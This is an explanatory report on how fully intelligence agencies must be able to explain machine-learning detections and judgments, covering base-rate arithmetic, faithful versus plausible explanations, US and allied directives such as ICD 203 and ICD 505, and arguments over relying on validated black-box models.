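# Explainability requirements for model-based intelligence judgments

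## Machine detections, intelligence judgments and kinds of explanation

Explainability requirements for model-based intelligence judgments are the rules and professional expectations for how fully an intelligence agency must be able to explain a machine-learning model's output when its staff rely on it. A machine-learning model is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Agencies use such models to find objects in imagery, sort documents and intercepted messages, match identities across records and draft assessments. Many of the models are black boxes, meaning that people can measure how often they are right but cannot follow how they get from input to output.

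Chris Scolese, director of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates US spy satellites, said in May 2026 that the office must be able to verify that a model's outputs are correct and also understand how the model arrived at them (NRO 2026). An agency can verify outputs without understanding how the model produced them, by running the model on cases whose true answers it already knows and counting the errors. This procedure is called validation. The dispute is over whether validation is enough for analysts to rely on a model, or whether the agency must also explain to someone why the model gave a particular output.

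### From collection to action

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, divides the British intelligence process into tasking, collection, analysis and dissemination. Suppose an official asks whether a neighbouring state is moving its missiles. A satellite photographs the area. Software cuts the image into tiles, and a model scores each one. A score above a set threshold produces a detection, which is a model output indicating that something of interest is present, such as a missile launcher in this image or a relevant message in a set of intercepts. An analyst examines the tile, compares it with older images and other sources, and judges that a missile brigade has probably left its barracks. A colleague reviews the reasoning and the agency issues a report.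 The customer, meaning the policymaker, commander or other official who receives the intelligence, then decides whether to move ships, summon an ambassador or wait.

The analyst's judgment goes well beyond the detection. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, separates puzzles, which new information can solve, from mysteries, which are rooted in human behaviour and may have no answer that an analyst could know. Whether the object in the tile is a launcher is a puzzle. Even a perfect explanation of the detector would not settle whether the government that owns the launcher intends to fire it, which is a mystery.

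This path is already routine at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government. Its director, Bredenkamp (2026), told a House subcommittee that analysts use computer vision, including the Maven programme, to detect objects so that they can sort, study and pass on intelligence faster. The agency expects its intake of data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Maven's detections also feed several other military platforms, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, so a detection may reach people who never open the image behind it. In June 2025, Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* quoted Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, on reports that go out without any person having touched them, under the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence).

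### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Suppose the satellite covers 1,000,000 tiles, 100 of which contain a launcher. The detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tiles.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher in tile | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No launcher | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

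Recall is the share of real launchers that the detector finds, here 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. The base rate is how common launchers are before anyone runs the detector: one tile in 10,000. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of empty tiles that the detector wrongly flags, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

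If the agency used the same detector in an area with one launcher in every 100 tiles, precision would be about 90%.

The same arithmetic applies to real searches. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) trained a detector on 101 Chinese air-defence sites, then searched some 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China that held 16 known sites. On test images, the detector recognised 99.0% of sites and correctly rejected 99.8% of images without one. Nearly every alarm was correct because the test had only four empty images for every site. In the search, the software examined about 19.7 million overlapping pieces of imagery and produced 354 candidate locations. These included all 16 sites, so recall was 100%, but precision was 4.5%. Every raw detection behind those candidates had scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so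 anyone who read the score as a probability would have been badly misled. Cannaday and colleagues warn that large numbers of errors cause "error fatigue" in the analysts who check them and turn those analysts against the tool.

An agency can reduce false alarms without explaining the model's detections. Cannaday and colleagues ran further detectors around each candidate, for launch pads, missiles and launcher vehicles, and combined the results. This cut the list to 55 locations, including all 16 sites. A stricter combination cut it to 26 but lost a site. People can also often find and fix the causes of false alarms. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) describes an excavator detector whose false alarms were often ground graders, which look similar. Retraining it with graders as a separate class raised precision from 81% to 91%.

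Even so, 39 of the 55 locations on the shorter Chinese list were wrong. Precision is an average over the whole list, so it can't help an analyst tell which ones, and the analyst therefore wants a reason for each alarm. Suppose that reading the reasons lets the analyst keep 90% of the true launcher alarms and discard 90% of the false ones. The 1,090 alarms become about 181, of which 81 are right, and precision rises from 8% to 45%. If the reasons look equally good for true and false alarms, the analyst reads 1,090 reasons and precision stays at 8%. In both cases, the analyst learns nothing about the ten launchers that the detector missed, because a tile without an alarm comes with no reason.

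### What counts as an explanation

Here, an explanation is information about why a model gave a particular output, offered to a particular person for a purpose. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines the term more broadly to include evidence about the process behind a system, including its documentation and the data used to develop it. This report treats that material separately as traceability, which is a record of the data, model version and steps behind an output, and need not show why the model gave it. The NGA's label provides traceability. Breaking Defense reported that it carries a grid showing whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the product, or both. A commander can learn from the label that no person checked the launcher, but not what in the image triggered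 the detection.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the alarm on this tile. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for example that it relies heavily on the concrete pad under a launcher. The detector used in the Chinese search may have relied on pads in a similar way. When Cannaday and colleagues added empty pads and launcher vehicles to the examples that their missile detector had to reject, the average rank of the real sites among the candidates fell from about 44 to about 79. They interpreted this as the effect of requiring the detector to ignore the background. An analyst who knew that a model relied on pads would check any alarm over a pad more carefully, but would still not know whether the pad or a vehicle had triggered this particular alarm.

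Four forms of explanation recur in the research:

| Form | What it provides | In the launcher case |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A share of the credit for the output for each part of the input | Most of the credit goes to the pad, little to the vehicle |
| Heat map, or saliency map | An attribution drawn over an image | A bright patch over the pad |
| Rationale | A passage of text marked as the reason for a classification | The sentence about a convoy in an intercept marked "relevant" |
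| Counterfactual explanation | What would have to differ in the input for the output to change | Without the pad, the tile would have scored below the threshold |

Most of these are post-hoc explanations, which a second method produces after a black box has given its output. One common technique builds a simpler stand-in model that imitates the black box around a single case. A guide for senior managers from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, cautions that such a stand-in may not hold for other cases. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough that its workings serve as the explanation. An example is a short list of rules about vehicle length, wheel spacing and distance from a road.

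An explanation can be convincing without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), plausibility does not depend on whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. For example, an imagery analyst will find a heat map that highlights the vehicle highly plausible. If the detector was actually responding to the pad, the map is unfaithful, and the next time the detector raises an alarm over an empty pad, the analyst will trust it for a bad reason. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, and give the example of a judge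 who reads a prediction of reoffending. Withholding explanations does not remove the danger because, as CREST observes, people who get none substitute their own hunches and expectations.

An explanation can also be faithful when the model is wrong about the world. If an alarm is false, a faithful explanation of what triggered it, such as the pad, may be the most useful thing an analyst can get.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot rate faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing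 to do with the model's reasoning. Such a system might be good enough for the analyst with 1,090 alarms, but it would be useless to an engineer trying to repair the detector and worse than useless to a court. Jacovi and Goldberg hold interpretable models to the same standard, so the claim that a model's workings explain it must be tested rather than assumed. Because any explanation simplifies, they expect none to be perfectly faithful and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts.

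### Five audiences, five questions

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that nobody should call a system interpretable without saying to whom. In one of their scenarios, a model helps to recognise the target of a kill-or-capture operation. Analysts operate the system, a mission commander decides whether to order the operation, a tribunal may later examine the order, and the decision affects the target "or agent identified as the target". These four roles, plus the colleague who reviews an analyst's draft, make five audiences for an explanation.

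The analyst needs to know whether a particular detection is right. Anything that separates true alarms from false ones helps, if it is quick enough to use on hundreds of tiles. The typical failure is overreliance, accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

The reviewer checks whether the argument holds, for example whether the judgment that a brigade has left its barracks would still stand if a detected launcher turned out to be a crane. Traceability may help the reviewer more than a heat map. When one detection feeds several platforms, it can reach the analyst through two of them and look like two sources, and only a record of where each report came from will reveal the repetition.

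The customer wants to know how far to rely on the judgment. Hughes and colleagues recommend that analysts see error rates, precision and recall at several thresholds, and the origin of the training data. Analysts would summarise these as the model's accuracy and past consistency, and then as a single confidence rating that informs the wording of the report. A single rating suits busy readers but hides whether the doubt comes from the detector or from the rest of the evidence. In one exercise, 16 senior officials generally saw AI-derived intelligence as a reason to investigate further, but not by itself as grounds for high-stakes action.

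The overseer, such as a court, inspector or parliamentary committee, reviews whether an agency acted lawfully and competently. If a strike follows the launcher report, an inspector will want to know which model version ran, what validation the agency had done on that terrain, and who could have stopped the process. Traceability again provides much of this, but an overseer may also need a faithful explanation to find out whether the model relied on something the law forbids.

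The person affected by a model's output needs to know what to rebut. In the launcher case, this could be the driver of a lorry that the detector mistook for a launcher, though the driver will probably never get a hearing. A challenge is more feasible in entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two records refer to the same person, organisation or thing. A traveller whom a model has confused with a suspect needs to know which records it joined. Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to challenge an output used against them. It conflicts with secrecy, because an explanation that lets an innocent driver object would also reveal to an enemy how to hide a launcher. Tomsett and colleagues note the same conflict.

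One explanation will rarely serve all five. Phillips and colleagues point out that a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to a reader without the training to follow it. Shortening it may make it clear but leave out what an expert needs. A separate report from CREST treats explanation as establishing common ground between two parties, and recommends fitting it to what the recipient already understands and hopes to gain.

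### What each kind of evidence can settle

Rules such as the US directives ICD 203, on analytic standards, and ICD 505, on artificial intelligence, specify what an agency must provide, but they do not establish whether providing it prevents mistakes. Arguments can show that a requirement rests on a confusion, such as mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one, but cannot measure error rates. Laboratory tests can measure faithfulness without relying on people's opinions, although they do not show what a tired analyst will do with the result.

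Controlled experiments can show whether people catch more errors when they have explanations, but they are hard to run on real intelligence work. Dstl found too few available analysts for statistically significant results. Interviews show what analysts and customers want, which may differ from what improves their decisions. Observing systems in use shows real workloads and habits, but rarely what would have happened without the explanation. Court and oversight records establish what an agency did or disclosed in particular cases, but they don't include errors that nobody noticed.

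## What directives and ethics principles require

The two main directives on analysis and AI in American intelligence require audits, labels, descriptions of sources and methods, and a person who answers for the result. Neither requires anyone to explain why a model gave a particular output. Explainability appears by name mostly in ethical principles, where good records or validation would often satisfy it.

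### Analytic standards applied to a model

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies of the US Intelligence Community, published Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. The directive applies to all of those agencies. It does not mention AI, so how it applies to a model's output is a matter of interpretation.

One of its nine "tradecraft standards" requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of "underlying sources, data, and methodologies". Relevant factors include accuracy, age, possible bias, and denial and deception, meaning an adversary's efforts to hide things or plant false signs. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, reads "methodologies" as covering an AI tool. On that reading, a report on the missile brigade should disclose that a model found the launcher,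 how often its alarms are right on similar terrain, and how easily a decoy would fool it. An agency can learn all of this through validation if the tests include decoys. It can meet the standard without an explanation of how the model works, though an explanation would help testers choose their decoys, since an adversary could fool a detector that relies on concrete pads by building empty ones.

Another standard, on uncertainty, requires analysts to express likelihood in fixed terms, each tied to a range of percentages: "almost no chance" means 1–5%, "unlikely" 20–45%, "likely" 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. Raw model scores cannot be read as these percentages. In the search for Chinese air-defence sites, scores above 0.9 would suggest "very likely" or better, but only 4.5% of the candidates were real, so the right term for an unchecked candidate was "almost no chance". Cross-checking with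 other detectors raised the share to 29%, or "unlikely", and the strictest combination raised it to 58%, or "likely". Each of these terms came from validation, without anyone having to explain a detection. The directive also requires analysts to give the causes of their uncertainty, such as gaps in knowledge and the age and amount of information. An analyst could list "we do not know what the model responded to" as one of the causes and still comply.

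The requirement to separate intelligence information from analysts' assumptions and judgments is harder to apply. ICD 203 defines a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. The satellite image is information, but "this tile contains a launcher" is a conclusion reached by software, and the directive has no category for that. An analyst who reports the detection as plain information hides an inference from the reader. Treating the detection as an assumption is safer, because analysts must state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. An analyst can do this even when the model is a black box, for example by writing, "We assume that the object is a launcher. If it is a crane, we have no evidence that the brigade has moved."

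ICD 203 also requires relevant information and coherent reasoning behind every judgment. In the launcher case, a person supplies the reasoning that connects the object in the tile to the movement of the brigade. But if a model combines thousands of indicators and puts the chance of an attack within a month at 70%, an analyst who forwards that figure has no explanation of why an attack is likely. The directive then arguably requires either an explanation of the forecast or a separate human argument for it. A defender of the model could answer that a long record of accurate forecasts is itself a coherent reason to believe the next one, and the directive's text does not settle whether such a record is enough.

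The directive's standards apply to "analytic products", and most of its duties fall on analysts. It leaves open whether a machine-generated report counts as an analytic product if no person worked on it.

### What ICD 505 adds

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed ICD 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the version amended to fit new executive orders, mainly on diversity programmes. It covers AI that the agencies develop, buy or use, but exempts some tools, such as free public ones that no agency has modified, from nearly all its provisions.

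The directive does not require anyone to explain an output. Most of its provisions concern audit and traceability. Agencies must be able to audit their AI for performance and compliance, do so periodically, and keep testing for unexpected changes in performance. They must track each model's provenance, enter it in a central registry, and maintain the traceability of data across inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". In the launcher example, these records would identify the image and the model version, and the audits would show how well the detector performs, but neither would explain why it raised the alarm. The word "practicable" lets the traceability requirement vary by system. An agency can usually record which documents it gave a language model to summarise, but tracing one sentence of the summary to the model's training data may be impossible.

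Staff remain responsible and accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. Recipients must be told, for instance by a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Staff must also understand the appropriate use of each AI tool they work with, which requires general knowledge of the tool and its limits.

The best case for an implied duty to explain rests on the requirement that staff be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI-derived findings when appropriate. Staff can reject a finding on authority alone, but they need grounds to challenge it. An imagery analyst can find grounds by looking at the image tile. An analyst who receives a list of 50 relevant messages from a million intercepts can read those 50, but can't check why the model left out the rest. If a model joins two travel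 records because of a statistical pattern across hundreds of fields, the analyst may have nothing independent to check. In such cases the right to challenge means little without some explanation of the output. Even on this generous reading, the right belongs only to intelligence staff, not to the customer or the traveller whose records the model joined.

ICD 505 also requires, "when relevant", that agencies design and deploy AI so that staff can follow ICD 203. Ambiguities in ICD 203 therefore also make it unclear how software should be designed. If ICD 203 requires coherent reasoning behind a forecast of an attack, a forecasting tool that offers none is badly designed under ICD 505, unless analysts can build the argument themselves.

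### Whether the rules are still in force

ICD 505 relies on National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and on a companion framework for managing risk. Agencies were to follow both when assessing the impact of their AI, and ODNI was to build the framework's restrictions and minimum practices into its own risk rules. One restriction barred agencies from issuing analysis based solely on AI outputs unless they warned the reader.

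On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the companion framework. ICD 505 is not automatically rescinded with them, because it cites statutes and an older executive order as its legal authority. Its own rule on notifying recipients therefore remains in force, even though the framework's warning rule does not. But its provisions on impact assessments and risk management now refer to withdrawn documents.

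In July 2026 ODNI still listed both ICD 203 and ICD 505, under a notice that all its policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". A listing is weak evidence that a policy is current, because the Intelligence Community's *AI Ethics* page still offered the companion framework that month, weeks after the White House had rescinded the memorandum behind it. In late 2026, ICD 203 most likely stands unchanged and ICD 505 most likely stands with some references to documents no longer in force, but the July listing can't rule out a later replacement.

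In March 2026, ODNI was preparing a new policy framework and standards, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). The White House then set a deadline of 3 September for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, after which the agencies must update their own policies to fit the memorandum.

The June memorandum indicates what those rules will emphasise. It requires agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it as needed. An agency could do all of this with a black box. The memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing and validation, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. It includes no duty to explain outputs. The privacy group EPIC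 argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. However, ICD 505 contained little about explanation that could be lost.

### From ethical principles to explanations

In its *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, adopted in 2020, the Intelligence Community promises "appropriate transparency to the public and our customers" about its AI methods, within the limits of security and law. Transparency about methods need not include a reason for any particular output. The principles do not modify or supersede existing law and policy.

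A companion ethics framework from the same year goes further, and consists largely of questions for the people who buy, build and use AI. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, counted ten areas of questions, including one on transparency, "to include explainability and interpretability". Officials must consider how much explainability a system's purpose requires and how they would answer a customer who asks "How do you know this?" A policymaker reading about the missile brigade would want to ask something close to that second question. But an office that considers these questions and decides that error rates are enough has still followed the framework.

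These documents have more legal weight than their tone suggests. ICD 505 requires privacy and civil liberties safeguards that include adherence to the ethics guidance. According to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, a federal statute also requires the Director's AI policies to follow that guidance. The closest these American rules come to an explanation requirement is therefore a duty to decide how much explanation a system needs.

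The Defense Department's 2020 ethical principles for AI cover several large intelligence agencies that belong to the department, including the NGA and the NRO. The "traceable" principle requires relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and of how the department develops and operates it, and requires auditable methods, data sources and documentation. This is something like a global explanation combined with traceability, and it does not require a reason for each alarm.

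NATO's 2021 AI strategy has a principle called "explainability and traceability", which requires AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, through methods that include review, verification and validation. A member state could therefore cite validation results as part of its compliance with the principle.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires that relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to make this possible. It acknowledges that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully, and accepts an audit of either the system or its outputs that satisfies the people formally accountable. The policy covers the ministry's own Defence Intelligence, but not GCHQ, which answers to the Foreign Secretary. Outside defence, the EU AI Act gives some people a right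 to an explanation, but it exempts systems used solely for national security.

Of the principles discussed here, only the four that Phillips and colleagues wrote for NIST directly require explanations. As McMahon restates them, a system should supply evidence or reasons for its outcomes and processes, make them understandable to individual users, and ensure that they correctly reflect how it generated the output. The last of these requirements is faithfulness, which none of the intelligence rules includes. The system should also operate only under the conditions for which it was designed, and only when it is confident enough. An imagery analyst would benefit most directly from the limit on operating conditions, since a detector trained on Chinese missile sites would have to decline to score unfamiliar desert terrain. But NIST offered the principles as guidance for explainable systems, and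 they do not oblige an intelligence agency to use such systems.

| Text | Must someone give a reason for a particular output? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 (2015) | Arguably, if the model supplies the judgment itself | Description of methods, stated uncertainty, sound argument |
| ICD 505 (2025) | Arguably, if staff have no other way to challenge the output | Audit, traceability, notice to recipients, responsible staff |
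| NSPM-11 (2026) | No | Testing, control, accountable leaders |
| Intelligence Community ethics principles and framework (2020) | Only if officials decide that the purpose calls for it | Appropriate transparency and accountability |
| Pentagon, "traceable" (2020) | No | Staff who understand the technology, auditable methods |
| NATO, "explainability and traceability" (2021) | Not clearly | Appropriate understanding, review and validation |
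| UK defence policy (2022) | Not if an audit satisfies the accountable people | Appropriate understanding of systems and outputs |
| NIST's four principles (2021) | Yes, but only as guidance | Understandable and faithful explanations, limits on use |

### McMahon's proposal to amend ICD 203

McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst writing at Harvard's Belfer Center, examined what a generative AI tool would have to do for its users to meet the ICD 203 standards on separating information from judgment and considering alternatives. Generative tools write new text, such as a draft assessment, while detectors only flag things. In one example, a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A summary that says the suspect drove "evasively" replaces these observations with an interpretation. McMahon wants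 the tool to report the observations in the source's own words, with citations, and to present any interpretation separately, with a source for what evasive driving looks like. He also wants it to revise its findings if a later report shows that someone else was driving, and to explain why an alternative reading is less persuasive.

Much of this is traceability, which an analyst can check without knowing how the model works internally. The analyst can open the cited report and see whether it says the driver ran the lights. The analyst can't use the same method to check a required explanation of why the tool preferred one reading. The tool can always generate a plausible explanation, and comparing it with the surveillance report will not show whether it describes what produced the preference.

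McMahon argues that analysts must be able to understand and explain how a tool reached its results, because otherwise they are unlikely to trust or use it. But the same report cites studies in which some knowledge workers relied on AI too much and let its judgment replace their own. For an agency that fears overreliance, the purpose of an explanation is to help analysts spot bad outputs, and making them more comfortable with the tool could make them less likely to do so.

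McMahon's proposed amendment is narrower than his argument. It would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He deliberately excludes the large volume of data that other machine-learning tools may have processed beforehand. An analyst could therefore satisfy the amendment with a sound argument about the missile brigade even if no one could explain how the launcher detector reached its results. ICD 203 already requires sound argument, so the amendment would mainly clarify that analysts who use AI must still meet that requirement.

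The limit also leaves a problem, which McMahon points out: an analyst may not know that a model sorted or flagged the material upstream, so any statement in the report about the use of AI would be "uncertain at best". ICD 505, which came seven months later, addresses this more directly by requiring notice to recipients. ODNI has not adopted McMahon's wording in the published ICD 203. The amendments to the 2015 text deal with an ombuds office for analysts' complaints and with annual training. McMahon also called for a standing working group on AI and analytic standards, and for a "pre-mortem" in which one committee would imagine how analysts might use a tool and another would work out how it could lead them into an intelligence failure.

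### Whether anyone complies

None of these texts can show what agencies do. According to the Intelligence Community's account of its standards, each agency must evaluate its own reports against ICD 203, and ODNI evaluates hundreds more a year from across the community, surveys thousands of analysts and managers, interviews senior customers and reports to Congress. Researchers have also turned the directive into a scorecard for grading analysis. But an evaluator reading a finished report on the missile brigade can grade its argument and its wording of uncertainty without learning that a model found the launcher, if its author left that out or never knew.

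Compliance with ICD 505 is even harder to see from outside. The directive requires that agency staff be able to review and verify the audits, but not that anyone publish them. Agencies may also waive minimum risk practices if they report each waiver to ODNI's chief AI officer, normally within three days. When the ethics principles appeared, Breaking Defense (2020) expected accountability to policymakers to come mainly from internal legal reviews and classified assessments by inspectors general. The public can therefore learn what the rules require of the launcher detector, but not whether the agency has audited it or waived the minimum risk practices.

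## Arguments over relying on detections nobody can explain

American rules mostly let agencies rely on a black-box model if they have tested it and can audit it. Whether analysts are right to rely on one depends partly on what makes a belief justified, which philosophers have debated for decades.

### The argument from reliability

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs, even if the believer cannot retrace the process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied it to computer simulations, and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended it to machine learning. For the launcher detector, the argument runs as follows:

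1. An analyst may believe a report that comes from a process that is usually right in the conditions at hand.
2. Validation can show how often a detector is right in those conditions without showing how it works.
3. An analyst can therefore be justified in believing a black box's detection.
4. If the black box is more accurate than the alternatives, an agency that rejects it for lack of an explanation will make more mistakes.

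The argument supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. In the launcher example, only 8% of the raw alarms were right, so an analyst is justified in believing that a given alarm has an 8% chance of being right, but not that the tile contains a launcher.

Supporters often point to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know exactly why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because theory suggested that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Some medical ethicists conclude that when little is known about causes, careful testing deserves more weight than a satisfying explanation. Theories in intelligence are also weak, but the field rarely has anything like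 a clinical trial, and its targets, unlike diseases, may deliberately try to evade detection.

Another argument for relying on unexplained detections is that many images would otherwise go unexamined. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, cite an earlier search for missile sites in south-east China in which a model matched human accuracy, at 90%, and worked eighty times faster. They also quote an NGA director's estimate that examining 20 years of future imagery by hand would take eight million analysts. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, reports a broader argument from CIA director John Ratcliffe that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. That is a reason to adopt imperfect tools, but it doesn't show that requiring explanations is what delays adoption.

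Durán argues that accuracy alone does not justify believing a model's output. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored about 95% on their measure of accuracy. When they shuffled the labels and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that nobody was justified in believing its classifications anyway, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network had no information about. He therefore wants three kinds of evidence: technical performance, a sound connection to established knowledge, and scrutiny by other experts, including attempts to replicate the results. A launcher detector can meet the second condition because launchers are physical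 objects with known shapes, but a model that flags "hostile intent" in travellers would struggle to meet it.

Durán argues that explaining how the face classifier worked would not have helped, because the measurements that produced a verdict cannot also justify it. He concedes that supporters of explanations could reply that seeing those measurements, such as the curve of the mouth, would show how little they had to do with crime.

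### Human sources and trained eyes

One argument is that it is a double standard to demand full reasons only from software, because analysts already rely on people and instruments whose workings they cannot inspect. They cannot see what an informant is thinking. They accept a laboratory's finding of nerve agent without redoing the chemistry, and an experienced imagery analyst may recognise a launcher before being able to say what gave it away. Customers see even less of the reasoning. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, the finished report reaches them without the alternative hypotheses that analysts considered or the source biases that they weighed.

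An argument in *AI and Expertise*, published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence in 2026, supports the same conclusion. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence itself as delegation. Policymakers cannot attend a foreign government's deliberations or watch an enemy's missiles, so they delegate both their senses and their "sense-making" to an intelligence service. If intelligence already depends on customers trusting work they cannot redo, an analyst who relies on a model is adding one more step of delegation.

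But delegating observation differs from delegating interpretation. An analyst who uses the launcher detector delegates some of the looking but still works out what the launcher means. An analyst who relies on a model to put the chance of an attack at 70% delegates that interpretation too. When the work is delegated to people, the customer can also usually call the analyst in and ask how the agency knows. If the analyst can only cite the model's output and no one can explain it, the customer loses the explanation that the older arrangement usually provided.

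The comparison with human sources has other limits. A case officer can ask an informant whether they saw the missiles or only heard about them, and can look for motives such as money or revenge. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) observes that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that help people notice when an expert may be wrong. But an engineer can show a detector thousands of altered images to learn what fools it, which no one can do with an informant. The comparison with laboratory tests is also limited, because a chemist understands the test even if the analyst may not. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that are opaque only in practice, to users without the time or training, from those that are opaque in principle, to everyone. It places systems trained on large datasets in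 both groups.

Agencies also generally do not treat human sources as sufficient on their own, and have regretted it when they did. The Iraqi defector known as Curveball made up claims about mobile weapons laboratories that became part of the American case for war in 2003, and American analysts had mostly read second-hand reports of what he said. The comparison supports using an unexplained detection as evidence, with the same suspicion and cross-checking that a good service applies to an informant, but not basing a judgment on that detection alone.

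### The case for demanding a reason

People who want explanations make three separate arguments, which call for different things.

One objection to relying on unexplained detections is that analysts must argue for their judgments, not merely report them. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, treats forming hypotheses, deciding between competing interpretations, assessing confidence and bringing out dissent as central to analysis. Without reasons, an output gives colleagues no argument to challenge. But this objection doesn't necessarily call for an explanation of how the model works. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) points out that people who ask "why?" about a decision usually want reasons that justify it, not just its causes. A heat map at best shows a cause, by marking the pixels that raised the score. An analyst can build the justification from other material, such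 as the detector's record, a radar image and the brigade's past behaviour. The objection is therefore strongest when the model supplies the judgment itself.

Another argument is that explanations help people find a model's mistakes. In a well-known medical case, a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die ranked people with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Doctors who used the scores to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger, and seeing why required examining what the model had learned. A warning model could similarly learn that closely watched groups rarely attack, when surveillance is what stopped them. Defenders of black boxes reply that the pneumonia model was accurate about deaths under existing care and that the mistake would lie in using it to answer a different question.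 That is fair, but someone has to notice that the question has changed, and ordinary validation on past patients would not have revealed it.

The last argument is that someone must answer for the result. Wood and Rebera argue that people, unlike machines, can bear moral responsibility, so keeping them prominent in the process preserves a chain of responsibility. They add that a person who is present may still lack the understanding or time to intervene. An official can still answer for the choice to rely on a detector by explaining which tests it passed, who approved it, and what checks followed. That might satisfy an inspector, but a lorry driver whose vehicle the detector mistook for a launcher would learn only that the system is usually right.

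### Few cases, changing conditions and deception

The reliability argument depends on its second step, the claim that validation can show how often the detector is right. In intelligence work, this is often hard to establish.

Suppose that an agency has photographs of 20 launchers whose identity it has confirmed, and the detector finds all of them. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

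*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Known launchers, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The Chinese air-defence search described earlier found all 16 known sites, but that result is still compatible with a miss rate of one in six. With one miss among 20 launchers, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 22%. Few agencies will have 300 confirmed examples of a rare foreign launcher. Empty tiles are much easier to collect, and testing about 3,000 of them without a false alarm would put the upper bound on the false-alarm rate near 0.1%. Validation is therefore likely to measure the false-alarm rate much more precisely than the miss rate.

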